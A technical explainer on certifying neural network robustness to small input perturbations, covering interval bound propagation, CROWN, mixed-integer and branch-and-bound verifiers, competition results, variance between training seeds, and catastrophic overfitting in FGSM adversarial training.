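$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - \tfrac12)\Big] \;-\; \sum_{k}\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_{k1} - q_{k2} - q_{k3})$$

Here q is x_i if the variable appears unnegated in clause k, and 1 − x_i if it appears negated. For inputs between 0 and 1, each square bracket is at most ½, and it equals ½ only if x_i is 0 or 1. Each term in the second sum is 0 if its clause is true and 1 if all three parts are false. So y can reach n/2 only at an input that satisfies the whole formula.

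This becomes a robustness query if the input is a grey picture with every x_i at 0.5, ε is 0.5, and the margin is n/2 − y. The margin is never negative in this box, and it reaches zero exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that decides whether the smallest margin is positive therefore also decides whether the formula is unsolvable. Strictly speaking, the search for a counterexample is the NP-complete problem, and proving robustness is its complement.

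The result concerns the worst case. Sälzer and Lange note that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded. A ReLU that stays on or off throughout the box adds no difficulty, since it is linear there. But according to Li and colleagues, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would certify, unless P equals NP.

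The simplest complete method tries every combination of on and off ReLUs. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues avoided most of them by extending the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving linear programs. Their program, Reluplex, searches for a counterexample while temporarily allowing some ReLUs to have the wrong output. It corrects these one by one and splits a ReLU into separate on and off cases only if it keeps needing correction. They used Reluplex to prove properties of prototype aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Finding the exact radius for a single input on a network of this size can still take several hours, as Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*.

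### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the cheapest of the usual methods. It carries a lowest and a highest possible value for every unit through the network, one layer at a time. On the two-input network at ε = 0.3, the steps are:

1. Each input lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so s lies between −0.6 and 0.6.
2. Adding the constants gives a range of 2.4 to 3.6 for s + 3, and −1.1 to 0.1 for s − 0.5.
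3. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it can be applied to the two ends of each range. This gives 2.4 to 3.6 for h₁ and 0 to 0.1 for h₂.
4. The margin is lowest when h₁ is as small and h₂ as large as possible: 2.4 − 8 × 0.1 − 2 = −0.4.

The bound is negative, so the verifier returns "unknown", even though the true smallest margin at ε = 0.3 is 0.4. IBP fails to prove robustness because it combines the value of h₁ at s = −0.6 with the value of h₂ at s = 0.6, and no single input produces both.

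For ε above 0.25, where h₂ can switch on, the IBP bound is

$$(3 - 2\varepsilon) - 8(2\varepsilon - 0.5) - 2 \;=\; 5 - 18\varepsilon$$

It stays positive up to ε = 5/18, or about 0.278. IBP therefore certifies a little over three quarters of the true radius.

For a full layer with weight matrix W and biases b, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, store each range as a centre μ and a radius r:

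$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary runs of the network.

They also tighten the last step. Suppose the correct class scores h₁ + 2h₂ and its rival scores 10h₂ + 2, which gives the same margin as before. At ε = 0.3, bounding the scores separately gives at least 2.4 for the correct class and at most 3 for the rival, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.6. This treats h₂ as 0 in one score and 0.1 in the other, although it can't be both at once. Subtracting the formulas before inserting the ranges removes the contradiction and raises the bound to −0.4.

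The ranges can grow quickly in deep networks. If a first-layer unit has the same weights as the earlier 3,072-input classifier, which average 0.01 in absolute value, its radius is 0.96 at ε = 8/255. A unit in the next layer that receives 1,000 such units, all switched on, through weights of the same size has a radius of 9.6. The actual effect of a perturbation may be far smaller, because raising some units usually lowers others.

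How loose IBP's bounds are depends on how the network was trained. Gowal and colleagues trained networks to have tight IBP bounds and compared IBP's results with those of a much slower exact solver. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, IBP failed to certify 68.44 per cent of the images and the exact solver failed to certify 67.96 per cent. The gap was wider at ε = 2/255, where IBP failed on 55.88 per cent and the exact solver on 49.98 per cent.

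### Linear relaxation

IBP ignores how units that depend on the same inputs vary together. Linear relaxation keeps some of this information by bounding each unit with lines instead of constants. CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, puts one line above and one line below each activation function. It then combines the lines into a linear function of the pixels that lies below the margin everywhere in the box.

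For a ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, there are three cases. If l is positive the unit is always on, so both lines are z itself. If u is negative the unit is always off, so both lines are 0. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is called unstable, and the usual lines are

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range. Any lower line with a slope α between 0 and 1 is valid.

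CROWN works backward from the output. It replaces each unit that raises the margin with its lower line and each unit that reduces the margin with its upper line, and repeats this layer by layer until the bound on the margin depends only on the pixels. It first needs the ranges l and u, which come either from IBP or from applying the same procedure to each earlier layer.

In the two-input network at ε = 0.3, h₁ is always on, so it equals s + 3. The input of h₂ ranges from −1.1 to 0.1, so h₂ is unstable. It has a weight of −8 in the margin and therefore needs the upper line, which works out at (s + 0.6)/12. Hence

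$$m \;\ge\; (s+3) - \tfrac{8}{12}(s+0.6) - 2 \;=\; \tfrac13 x_1 + \tfrac13 x_2 + 0.6$$

The right side is a linear classifier's score, so its minimum over the box is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This is the same formula that makes FGSM exact for linear classifiers. Here the minimum is 0.6 − 0.3 × ⅔ = 0.4. Because this bound is positive, it proves the network robust at ε = 0.3, which IBP could not do. For an ℓ2 limit, CROWN replaces the sum of the absolute weights with their Euclidean length.

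The bound of 0.4 is also the true smallest margin, and linear relaxation is exact for this network at every ε below 1.5, the size at which h₁ can start to switch off. The margin rises with slope 1, then falls with slope −7, so it is concave in s. A concave function on an interval lies on or above the straight line between its endpoints and has its minimum at one of them. CROWN produces that line, which agrees with the margin at both ends. At ε = 0.4, the line's minimum is −0.6, at the corner (0.4, 0.4). A negative bound alone doesn't prove that a counterexample exists, but running the network at that corner also gives −0.6, so the corner is a counterexample that FGSM missed.

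Real networks are rarely so convenient. Their units depend on many different combinations of pixels, and no single picture puts all of them at the ends of their ranges. A second small example shows the effect. Let both inputs range from −1 to 1, and let

$$h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2), \qquad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), \qquad m = 2.5 - h_3 - h_4$$

The true smallest margin is 0.5, for example at (1, 1), where h₃ is 2 and h₄ is 0. Both units' inputs range from −2 to 2, so the upper lines are (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. Their sum, x₁ + 2, can reach 3, so the bound is −0.5. At (1, 1) the input to h₄ is in the middle of its range, so the upper line equals 1 although h₄ is 0. This margin is concave too, but it depends on two directions, so concavity no longer makes the relaxation exact.

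The errors also build up with depth. A loose range for an early unit moves its upper line further from the ReLU, which loosens the ranges in the next layer. Units that raise the margin also add errors, because a single lower line can't match both pieces of a ReLU.

The choice of slope α for the lower line can tighten the bound. For example, ReLU(z) − z/2 has a true minimum of 0 for z between −1 and 2. A slope of 0 gives a bound of −1, a slope of 1 gives −0.5, and a slope of 0.5 gives 0. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, always gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN chooses a slope for each unit separately, and Zhang and colleagues report certified radii up to 26 per cent larger than Fast-Lin's. α-CROWN, the optimised form, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the proof holds even if the optimiser stops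 early. In the two-input network α has no effect, because the bound uses the upper line for the only unstable unit.

For a network with l layers of w units each, Li and colleagues give a running time proportional to lw² for interval bounds and lw³ for linear bounds. Complete methods can take time on the order of 2^(lw). Zhang and colleagues could bound a network with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core.

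### Mixed-integer programming

A ReLU is linear except for the choice between on and off. Mixed-integer programming represents this choice with a variable that may be only 0 or 1, and leaves everything else as linear constraints. Tjeng and colleagues developed a widely used version for robustness. Sälzer and Lange describe an equivalent encoding of a unit h = ReLU(z) with input between l and u:

$$h - r = z, \quad h \ge 0, \quad r \ge 0, \quad h \le u(1-a), \quad r \le -l\,a, \quad a \in \{0,1\}$$

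If a is 0, then r must be 0 and h equals z, so the unit is on. If a is 1, then h must be 0 and z can't be positive, so the unit is off. The encoding needs a finite range for every unit, and each unit has one because the box limits every pixel. Units that are always on or always off don't need the variable a.

In the two-input network at ε = 0.4, only h₂ needs a binary variable, a. With a = 0, s lies between 0.5 and 0.8, and the margin is 5 − 7s, which has a minimum of −0.6. With a = 1, s lies between −0.8 and 0.5, and the margin is 1 + s, which has a minimum of 0.2. The solver returns the lower minimum, −0.6, and the input that produces it, (0.4, 0.4), which is the counterexample.

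With thousands of such variables, a solver can't try every combination. It first allows each a to take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. Eliminating a from the constraints then gives

$$h \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

which is CROWN's upper line again. The relaxed problem gives a lower bound, and the solver fixes individual variables to 0 or 1 only where the bound is too loose. Narrow ranges for l and u make the relaxation tighter and reduce the number of unstable units, so a better bounding method at the start can save a great deal of searching.

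Gowal and colleagues gave Gurobi, a commercial solver, ten minutes per image. If it didn't finish, they tried the linear relaxation alone, and if that failed too, they counted the image as not robust. For one small MNIST network, this happened to 3 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.1 and 58 at ε = 0.3. The count is sound because it includes only images proven robust, but it may underestimate the robust accuracy.

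### Branch and bound

Mixed-integer solvers are an instance of a more general method, branch and bound, which specialised verifiers combine with faster bounds:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, this part of the problem is finished.
2. Run the network on promising inputs. If one has a negative margin, stop and return it.
3. Otherwise pick an unstable ReLU and split the problem into two, one where the unit is on and one where it is off.
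4. Repeat for both halves. If every part ends with a positive bound, the whole box is proven.

IBP can verify the two-input network at ε = 0.3 with one split on h₂. When h₂ is off, s lies between −0.6 and 0.5, so h₁ is at least 2.4, h₂ is 0, and the margin is at least 0.4. When h₂ is on, s lies between 0.5 and 0.6, so h₁ is at least 3.5, h₂ is at most 0.1, and the margin is at least 3.5 − 0.8 − 2 = 0.7. The two cases cover the whole box, and both bounds are positive.

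The split extends the radius that IBP can prove from 5/18 to 11/32 (about 0.344), still short of 5/14. At ε = 0.35, IBP gives a lower bound of −0.1 on the margin for the case where h₂ is on. But neither unit is unstable after the split, so the margin in this case is 5 − 7s, and its exact minimum is 0.1. The table below gives the bounds at four perturbation sizes.

| | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.35 | ε = 0.4 |
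|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of the FGSM image | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| True smallest margin | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| IBP bound | 0.6 | −0.4 | −1.3 | −2.2 |
| IBP bound after splitting on h₂ | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Linear relaxation bound | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.6 |

Branch and bound can be complete for the same reason. A network has finitely many ReLUs, and once splitting has fixed all the unstable ones, the margin is linear and a linear program finds its exact minimum. But the number of parts can double with every further split. In the example with h₃ and h₄, the first bound is −0.5. Splitting on h₃ proves the half where h₃ is off, with a bound of 0.5, but leaves the other half at −0.5. Splitting that half on h₄ gives 0.5 in both parts and completes the proof after five bounds.

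A split helps only if the bounding method uses the new information. On the branch where h₂ is on, s must be at least 0.5, but a method that merely replaces h₂ with s − 0.5 still lets s range over the whole box when it bounds other units. At ε = 0.3 it would put the minimum of h₁ at 2.4 instead of 3.5. β-CROWN corrects this by subtracting a multiple β ≥ 0 of the quantity that the split has made non-negative. Since s − 0.5 is not negative on this branch,

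$$h_1 \;\ge\; (s+3) - \beta(s-0.5)$$

With β = 1, the right side equals the exact minimum, 3.5, for every s. Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for good values by gradient ascent, as it does for α.

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, combines all these parts. It computes bounds on graphics processors, which handle many subproblems at once. For smaller networks, it can pass ranges from α-CROWN to a mixed-integer solver. It also tightens the relaxation with cutting planes, which are extra constraints that link several ReLUs. Even so, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* notes that verifiers can't certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time.

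### Why the choice of attack does not matter

In these calculations, the verifier uses the weights, the image, the norm and ε to bound the margin over the whole box, without running an attack. At ε = 0.3, FGSM would produce the picture (−0.3, −0.3), which is one point in that box. The proof covers that picture and every other picture that PGD, random noise or a future attack could produce within the same limit. Gradient masking can't invalidate the proof, because the proof doesn't rely on the gradient at any particular point leading to the worst picture. All of this assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round their results.

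A failed attack, by contrast, says little about the rest of the box. At ε = 0.4, suppose that an attacker starts from a random point and follows the gradient towards lower margins in small steps. Starts with s above 0.5 lead to (0.4, 0.4), the counterexample. All others lead to (−0.4, −0.4), where the margin is 0.2 and the attack stops. The successful starts fill a triangle in one corner of the box, with two sides of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so their share is

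$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times 0.3^2}{0.8^2} = \frac{0.045}{0.64} \approx 7\%$$

Ten random starts would all miss the misclassified region about 48 per cent of the time, and the attacker would need 64 starts to reduce that chance below 1 per cent. Random sampling without a gradient does even worse, because only about 0.6 per cent of the box is misclassified.

Gowal and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on MNIST. They ran PGD on a picture of an eight at ε = 0.1, with 200 steps from each of ten random starts, and the network still classified the worst picture PGD found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a picture within the same ε that the network classified as a two.

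A proof covers only the box it was computed for, though. The proof at ε = 0.3 covers the box around (0, 0). If the image is (0.1, 0.1) instead, the same ε allows (0.4, 0.4), which the network misclassifies.

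## How far attack results and proofs lie apart

After an attack and a verifier have both run on a test set, some correctly classified images usually have neither a counterexample nor a proof. These undecided images make up the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. If an undecided image is robust, the verifier failed to prove it; if it isn't, the attack failed to break it. The gap therefore has two parts:

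$$A_{\text{attack}} - A_{\text{cert}} \;=\; (A_{\text{attack}} - A_{\text{true}}) \;+\; (A_{\text{true}} - A_{\text{cert}})$$

The first bracket is the share of images that are vulnerable but that the attack failed to break, and the second is the share that are robust but that the verifier failed to prove robust. An evaluator can't compute either bracket directly, because true robust accuracy is unknown. But further tests can settle some of the undecided images, and the evaluator can usually tell why an image was undecided from the test that settled it.

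### Why an image stays undecided

There are three common causes:

- The attack missed a counterexample. A stronger attack or a complete verifier may find it, which lowers the upper limit on true robust accuracy.
- The verifier's bound was loose. The verifier finished its calculation and returned a negative bound, but a tighter relaxation of the same problem gives a positive one.
- The verifier ran out of time. The log records this, but a timeout alone doesn't reveal whether the image is robust.

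In a complete verifier, loose bounds show up as timeouts, because they force it to split the problem more often.

Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, give an example of a loose bound on a single image. They used semidefinite programming (SDP), which is usually tighter than linear relaxation but much slower. A ReLU with input z and output h satisfies

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h(h-z) = 0$$

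and no other value of h does. The last condition multiplies unknowns together, which makes the problem hard. SDP replaces each product with a new variable and arranges these variables in a matrix. It then requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, a condition that all real tables of products satisfy but some impossible ones satisfy too.

The image was a handwritten 8. With the first two conditions left out, the lower bound on the margin was positive against eight of the nine other digits but −0.036 against the 2, so the proof failed. With all three conditions, the bound against the 2 rose to 0.179 and the proof succeeded. The first bound was loose, since the network and the image were the same in both cases.

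The same comparison over a whole sample shows how much of a gap comes from loose bounds. Maleki and colleagues tested two MNIST networks, each with 500 hidden units, at ε = 0.1. One was trained with an SDP-based method and the other with one based on linear relaxation.

| | SDP-trained network | Linear-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Proven by linear relaxation | 42% | 82% |
| Proven by SDP | 88% | 88% |
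| Broken by PGD | 10% | 12% |

For the SDP-trained network, linear relaxation and PGD leave 48 per cent of the images undecided. SDP proves robustness for 46 of those 48 percentage points, so almost the whole gap came from loose linear bounds. For the other network, the SDP proofs and the counterexamples together cover every image, so true robust accuracy on the sample is exactly 88 per cent. An evaluator with only the linear verifier would have rated that network 40 points more robust, although the two networks' true robust accuracies differ by at most two points. The percentages are all even, which suggests a sample of about 50 images, so two points may be a single image.

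Li and colleagues also found that a network trained for one kind of verifier often gets a poor result from another. A low certified accuracy can therefore mean that the verifier doesn't suit the network.

### Combining verifiers

One valid proof is enough, so an evaluator can run several sound verifiers and count every image that any of them proves. The method that Maleki and colleagues propose, Cascading Robustness Verification, starts with the fastest verifier and passes on only the images it couldn't prove. With two verifiers that take T₁ and T₂ per image, and N₁ of N images proven by the first, the total time is

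$$N\,T_1 + (N-N_1)\,T_2$$

If T₁ is negligible, the saving over running the slow verifier on everything is N₁/N. In the experiment at ε = 0.1, the savings were 42 and 82 per cent, equal to the shares that linear relaxation had proven. Starting the SDP stage with fewer constraints and skipping those that added little raised the savings to 66 and 89.5 per cent.

The cascade can also prove more images robust than either verifier alone. In another of their MNIST examples, linear relaxation proved 14 per cent of the images and SDP proved 22 per cent. Together they proved 36 per cent, and the upper limit on robust accuracy was 48 per cent. The two methods therefore had no proved images in common, which is strange if SDP is the tighter one. Maleki and colleagues explain that the SDP solver often failed to converge. Numerical failure can thus also leave images undecided, and an evaluator who looked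 only at the final percentages would mistake it for a loose bound.

The savings are less impressive than they look because SDP is a slow baseline. Li and colleagues report that it takes several hours to a day for a network with about a thousand units, while linear relaxation and complete verifiers can finish within minutes, and they recommend those methods instead. Maleki and colleagues didn't try a complete verifier on their two small networks, where it might have settled the remaining images.

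### Six networks and 2,994 timeouts

Timeouts are a bigger problem on larger networks, even after training designed to make proofs easier. Ladner and colleagues give results for six such networks, all convolutional, including the two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 described earlier. With the same limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of α,β-CROWN's 60,000 queries (4.99 per cent) timed out.

The last column of the table gives a calculated range, not a reported result. The range runs from certified accuracy to certified accuracy plus timeouts, and it assumes that every other query ended in a correct verdict.

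| Data set and ε | Network | Clean | Certified | Timed out | Range for true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
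| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, so the order is undecided in all three, though some orders are more likely than others. If the same share of timeouts is robust in both networks of a pair, the standard network is ahead at 8/255 and the wide one is ahead on TinyImageNet, whatever the share. At 2/255, the wide network is ahead of the standard one if that share exceeds about 74 per cent, although its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

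The wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 accounts for nearly half of all timeouts. Its certified accuracy is 25.09 points below its clean accuracy. Timeouts make up 14.33 points of that gap, and images with a counterexample make up the other 10.76. For the standard network at 8/255, timeouts make up 1.34 points and images with a counterexample make up 20.36. The standard network's certified accuracy is low because most of the unproven images are vulnerable, and a faster verifier could raise it by at most 1.34 points.

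The runs that timed out took 2,994,000 seconds of computing, or almost 35 days. The 2026 competition turned these networks into a benchmark of 60 images, ten per network. For each network, the organisers drew two images that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that had timed out. The time limit averaged six minutes per image. α,β-CROWN did best, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples, and left 22 images undecided.

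### Attacking before proving

Many verifiers begin with an attack. A counterexample settles the image at once, whereas a verifier that starts with bounds may split a vulnerable image into thousands of subproblems before it reaches the part that contains the failure. If an attack takes a seconds, a proof attempt takes v seconds, and the attack breaks a share q of the images, the average time per image is

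$$a + (1-q)\,v$$

Running the attack before attempting a proof saves time on average if the attack takes less time than the proof attempt multiplied by the fraction of images the attack breaks. With a one-second attack and a five-minute proof attempt, the attack must break more than one image in 300. For a robust image, the attack adds only one second to the five minutes.

The tools in the competition combine attacks with proofs in different ways. NNV tries a fixed number of sample inputs before it computes any bounds. n2v uses PGD, and Agate runs its attack while it computes interval bounds. The order affects only the running time, since the proof doesn't depend on the attack.

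SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered as a baseline, first runs the PGD attack. If the attack finds no adversarial example, SuperSimple computes a CROWN bound and then an α-CROWN bound. If neither bound is positive, it returns "unknown", because it can't split the problem to continue searching for a proof.

### How much a full search adds

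Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN shows what branch and bound adds to a simple attack and a simple bound. In the competition's regular track, the best tool on each of the 24 benchmarks received 100 points, so the maximum score was 2,400. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344.0 points, followed by a new verifier called Vibecheck with 2,278.6. SuperSimple came ninth of thirteen with 665.3.

Over the whole track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. These totals aren't directly comparable, because Ladner and colleagues list SuperSimple as having entered 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN 24. On the 16 regular-track benchmarks where SuperSimple appears in the results, α,β-CROWN found 1,087 counterexamples and 1,607 proofs. On these benchmarks, SuperSimple found 93 per cent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 34 per cent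 as many proofs.

Many of those cases do not involve images. A sentence-classification benchmark supplied 662 of SuperSimple's 1,007 counterexamples, and others concern aircraft collision avoidance or power grids. The next table covers four benchmarks that test small changes to ordinary images. CORA contains networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number images.

| Benchmark | Images | SuperSimple: broken | SuperSimple: proven | α,β-CROWN: broken | α,β-CROWN: proven |
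|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 180 | 126 | 21 | 127 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 33 | 0 | 33 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 35 | 0 | 38 | 139 |
| Certified training | 60 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 27 |
| Total | 640 | 205 | 21 | 209 | 318 |

SuperSimple left 414 of the 640 images undecided, and α,β-CROWN left 113. α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 297 more images but found only four more counterexamples, so nearly all of the improvement came from tighter bounds and splitting. These are totals, and the two tools may have found counterexamples for slightly different images, but that would hardly affect a difference this large.

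The choice of images exaggerates the weakness of simple bounds. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the benchmark organisers had removed images that plain CROWN could verify, so SuperSimple's zeros there were to be expected. Simple bounds did much better on benchmarks without this filtering. On CORA, SuperSimple settled 147 images and α,β-CROWN settled 152. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 cases and α,β-CROWN settled all of them.

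### When PGD misses a counterexample

PGD and α,β-CROWN found nearly the same number of counterexamples, which suggests that PGD rarely misses one on these benchmarks. This isn't proof, because the 113 images that α,β-CROWN left undecided may have counterexamples that neither tool found. Only a comparison with exact results can measure how often an attack misses a counterexample.

Tjeng and colleagues made that comparison in their 2019 paper on mixed-integer programming. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.1, they found counterexamples for 4.38 per cent of the test images and proved the rest robust. On every network they tested, their solver found more counterexamples than a strong gradient attack did. Their networks were small, and exact results for a whole test set are still infeasible for networks like the six in the competition.

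SoundnessBench, the competition's set of artificial problems with hidden counterexamples, gives a more recent comparison. SuperSimple and n2v, which both use PGD, found none and 14 of the counterexamples respectively, while Vibecheck found 39 and α,β-CROWN 45. PGD can therefore miss nearly all the counterexamples that a more thorough search finds, and how many it finds also depends on the implementation. But the designers chose these problems to defeat PGD, so the results don't measure how often it misses counterexamples on photographs.

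### Two hundred undecided images

One benchmark consists almost entirely of undecided images. The α,β-CROWN team trained two small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, mainly with PGD, and tested them at ε = 1/255. The networks have two and three layers, with clean accuracies of 59.78 and 62.21 per cent. The team removed every image that PGD could break with 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points, which takes up to 100,000 gradients per image. They also removed images that a method like CROWN could easily prove robust, then drew 100 of the remaining images for each network.

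On this selection, accuracy under attack is 100 per cent by design, and certified accuracy with the simple verifier is close to zero. With 100 seconds per image, the tools in the competition reported these numbers of proofs:

| Verifier | Proofs out of 200 |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

No tool found a counterexample. If α,β-CROWN's proofs are correct, at least 61.5 per cent of the images had been undecided only because the first bound was loose. The other 77 images may also be robust, or may have counterexamples that a search using 100,000 gradients missed.

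If ACT's result is correct, all 200 images are robust, but the result needs independent confirmation. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose false proofs, because the filter removed most images with known counterexamples. ACT also returned ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

These images are unrepresentative because the filter left out all the easy cases on both sides. The proportion proven doesn't measure the robust accuracy of the two transformers, but it suggests whether images that remain undecided after a very thorough attack tend to be robust. If the same proportion of the two CIFAR-10 networks' timeouts at 2/255 were robust, 61.5 per cent, the standard network would stay ahead. If most of the 77 unsettled images are also robust, the proportion could pass the 74 per cent at which the wide network takes the lead.

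### Variation between training runs

Even a precise result for one network may not hold for another trained in the same way, because training uses random numbers, for instance to set the initial weights. A seed determines these numbers. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small residual networks on MNIST, changing only the seed. They stopped each run when test accuracy reached 99.4 per cent, then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for every network. They limited the verifier to five minutes per image because in earlier competitions it had solved few further cases after that.

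| ε on MNIST | Mean share proven | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The networks had very different certified results, even though the standard deviation in their clean accuracy was only 0.057 points. The spread is so large partly because the mean share of images proven robust drops steeply, by 59 points as ε rises from 0.006 to 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001 in the perturbation size that the networks can tolerate, about a seventh of ε. The networks would look much more alike if they were compared by certified radius instead of by the share proven at one fixed ε.

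Le and Cao repeated the experiment on pictures of the surface of Mars, in which the network had to detect frost. The standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at the five smaller perturbation sizes and 11.8 points at the largest, 0.0009. They compared their results with 11 papers on certified robustness that reported no confidence intervals. Each paper's largest improvement was between 2.04 and 9.85 points, and Le and Cao argue that differences between seeds could account for gains of that size.

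The case for reporting results over several seeds is strong, but the experiment doesn't show that those 11 improvements were luck. Le and Cao describe only ordinary training, while the papers they surveyed concern networks built or trained for certified robustness, whose results may vary less between seeds. The evidence from the Mars pictures is also weak. The largest standard deviation there exceeds an improvement of 8.5 points with a p-value of 0.046, but this was the most extreme result among six perturbation sizes, and correcting for that choice would remove the statistical significance.

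Le and Cao also checked whether a seed that does well on some images does well on others. They split the 100 images into two halves and correlated the ten networks' results on one half with their results on the other. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966, so the differences clearly came from the networks. On the Mars pictures it ranged from 0.311 to 0.834, and with only 50 images in each half, part of the apparent difference between seeds probably came from the choice of images.

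The study counts proofs but reports no attack results. A network with many vulnerable images and a robust network whose proofs time out could therefore get the same low score. Running PGD on the same images would have helped show how much of the variation came from the networks' robustness and how much from the difficulty of proving it.

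## Training against FGSM and training for certificates

Attacks and proofs can be used to train a network as well as to test it. Training against an attack raises accuracy under attack, but a verifier can often certify almost nothing about the resulting network. Training on a provable bound makes a network far easier to certify but lowers its clean accuracy. For one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, clean accuracy is 23 percentage points lower than with training against PGD.

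### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to lower the average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training lowers the average of the highest loss in each picture's box:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} J(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Finding the maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and solving it exactly is as hard as complete verification. In practice, training approximates the maximum with an attack. For each batch of pictures, the training program attacks the current network, treats the perturbed pictures as fixed, and updates the weights to lower the loss on them. Each update needs the attack's gradients plus one with respect to the weights, so ten-step PGD needs eleven gradients per update and FGSM needs two. On CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao measured 33 minutes for FGSM training and 116 minutes for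 PGD training.

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the examples an attack finds. That loss is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so it can fall while the worst-case loss stays high.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced adversarial training with FGSM in 2014, giving equal weight to the loss on the clean picture and the loss on its FGSM version. This training reduced a maxout network's error on FGSM versions of MNIST pictures from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent at ε = 0.25. Because the error was also measured with FGSM, it may have been higher under a stronger attack. Three years later, Madry and colleagues made PGD the standard attack for generating the training pictures.

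### Catastrophic overfitting

In 2020 Wong, Rice and Kolter described a failure specific to FGSM training, which they called catastrophic overfitting. Within a few epochs (passes through the training data), and often within one, accuracy under PGD falls to about zero while accuracy under FGSM rises. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images perturbed by FGSM with a random start. The perturbation size was probably 16/255, the value given for a related experiment in the paper.

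| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At its best PGD accuracy | 54.69% | 34.31% | 26.01% | 17.85% | 12.63% |
| At the end of training | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Certified accuracy at this ε must be zero, because it can't exceed accuracy under any attack, but an evaluator who ran only FGSM would conclude that robustness had more than doubled. Weaker attacks can also understate the collapse. Another single-step method in the same experiments, FGSM-MEP, ended with 11.40 per cent accuracy under ten steps of PGD, 3.74 under fifty and 0.08 under AutoAttack, so its certified accuracy is at most 0.08 per cent.

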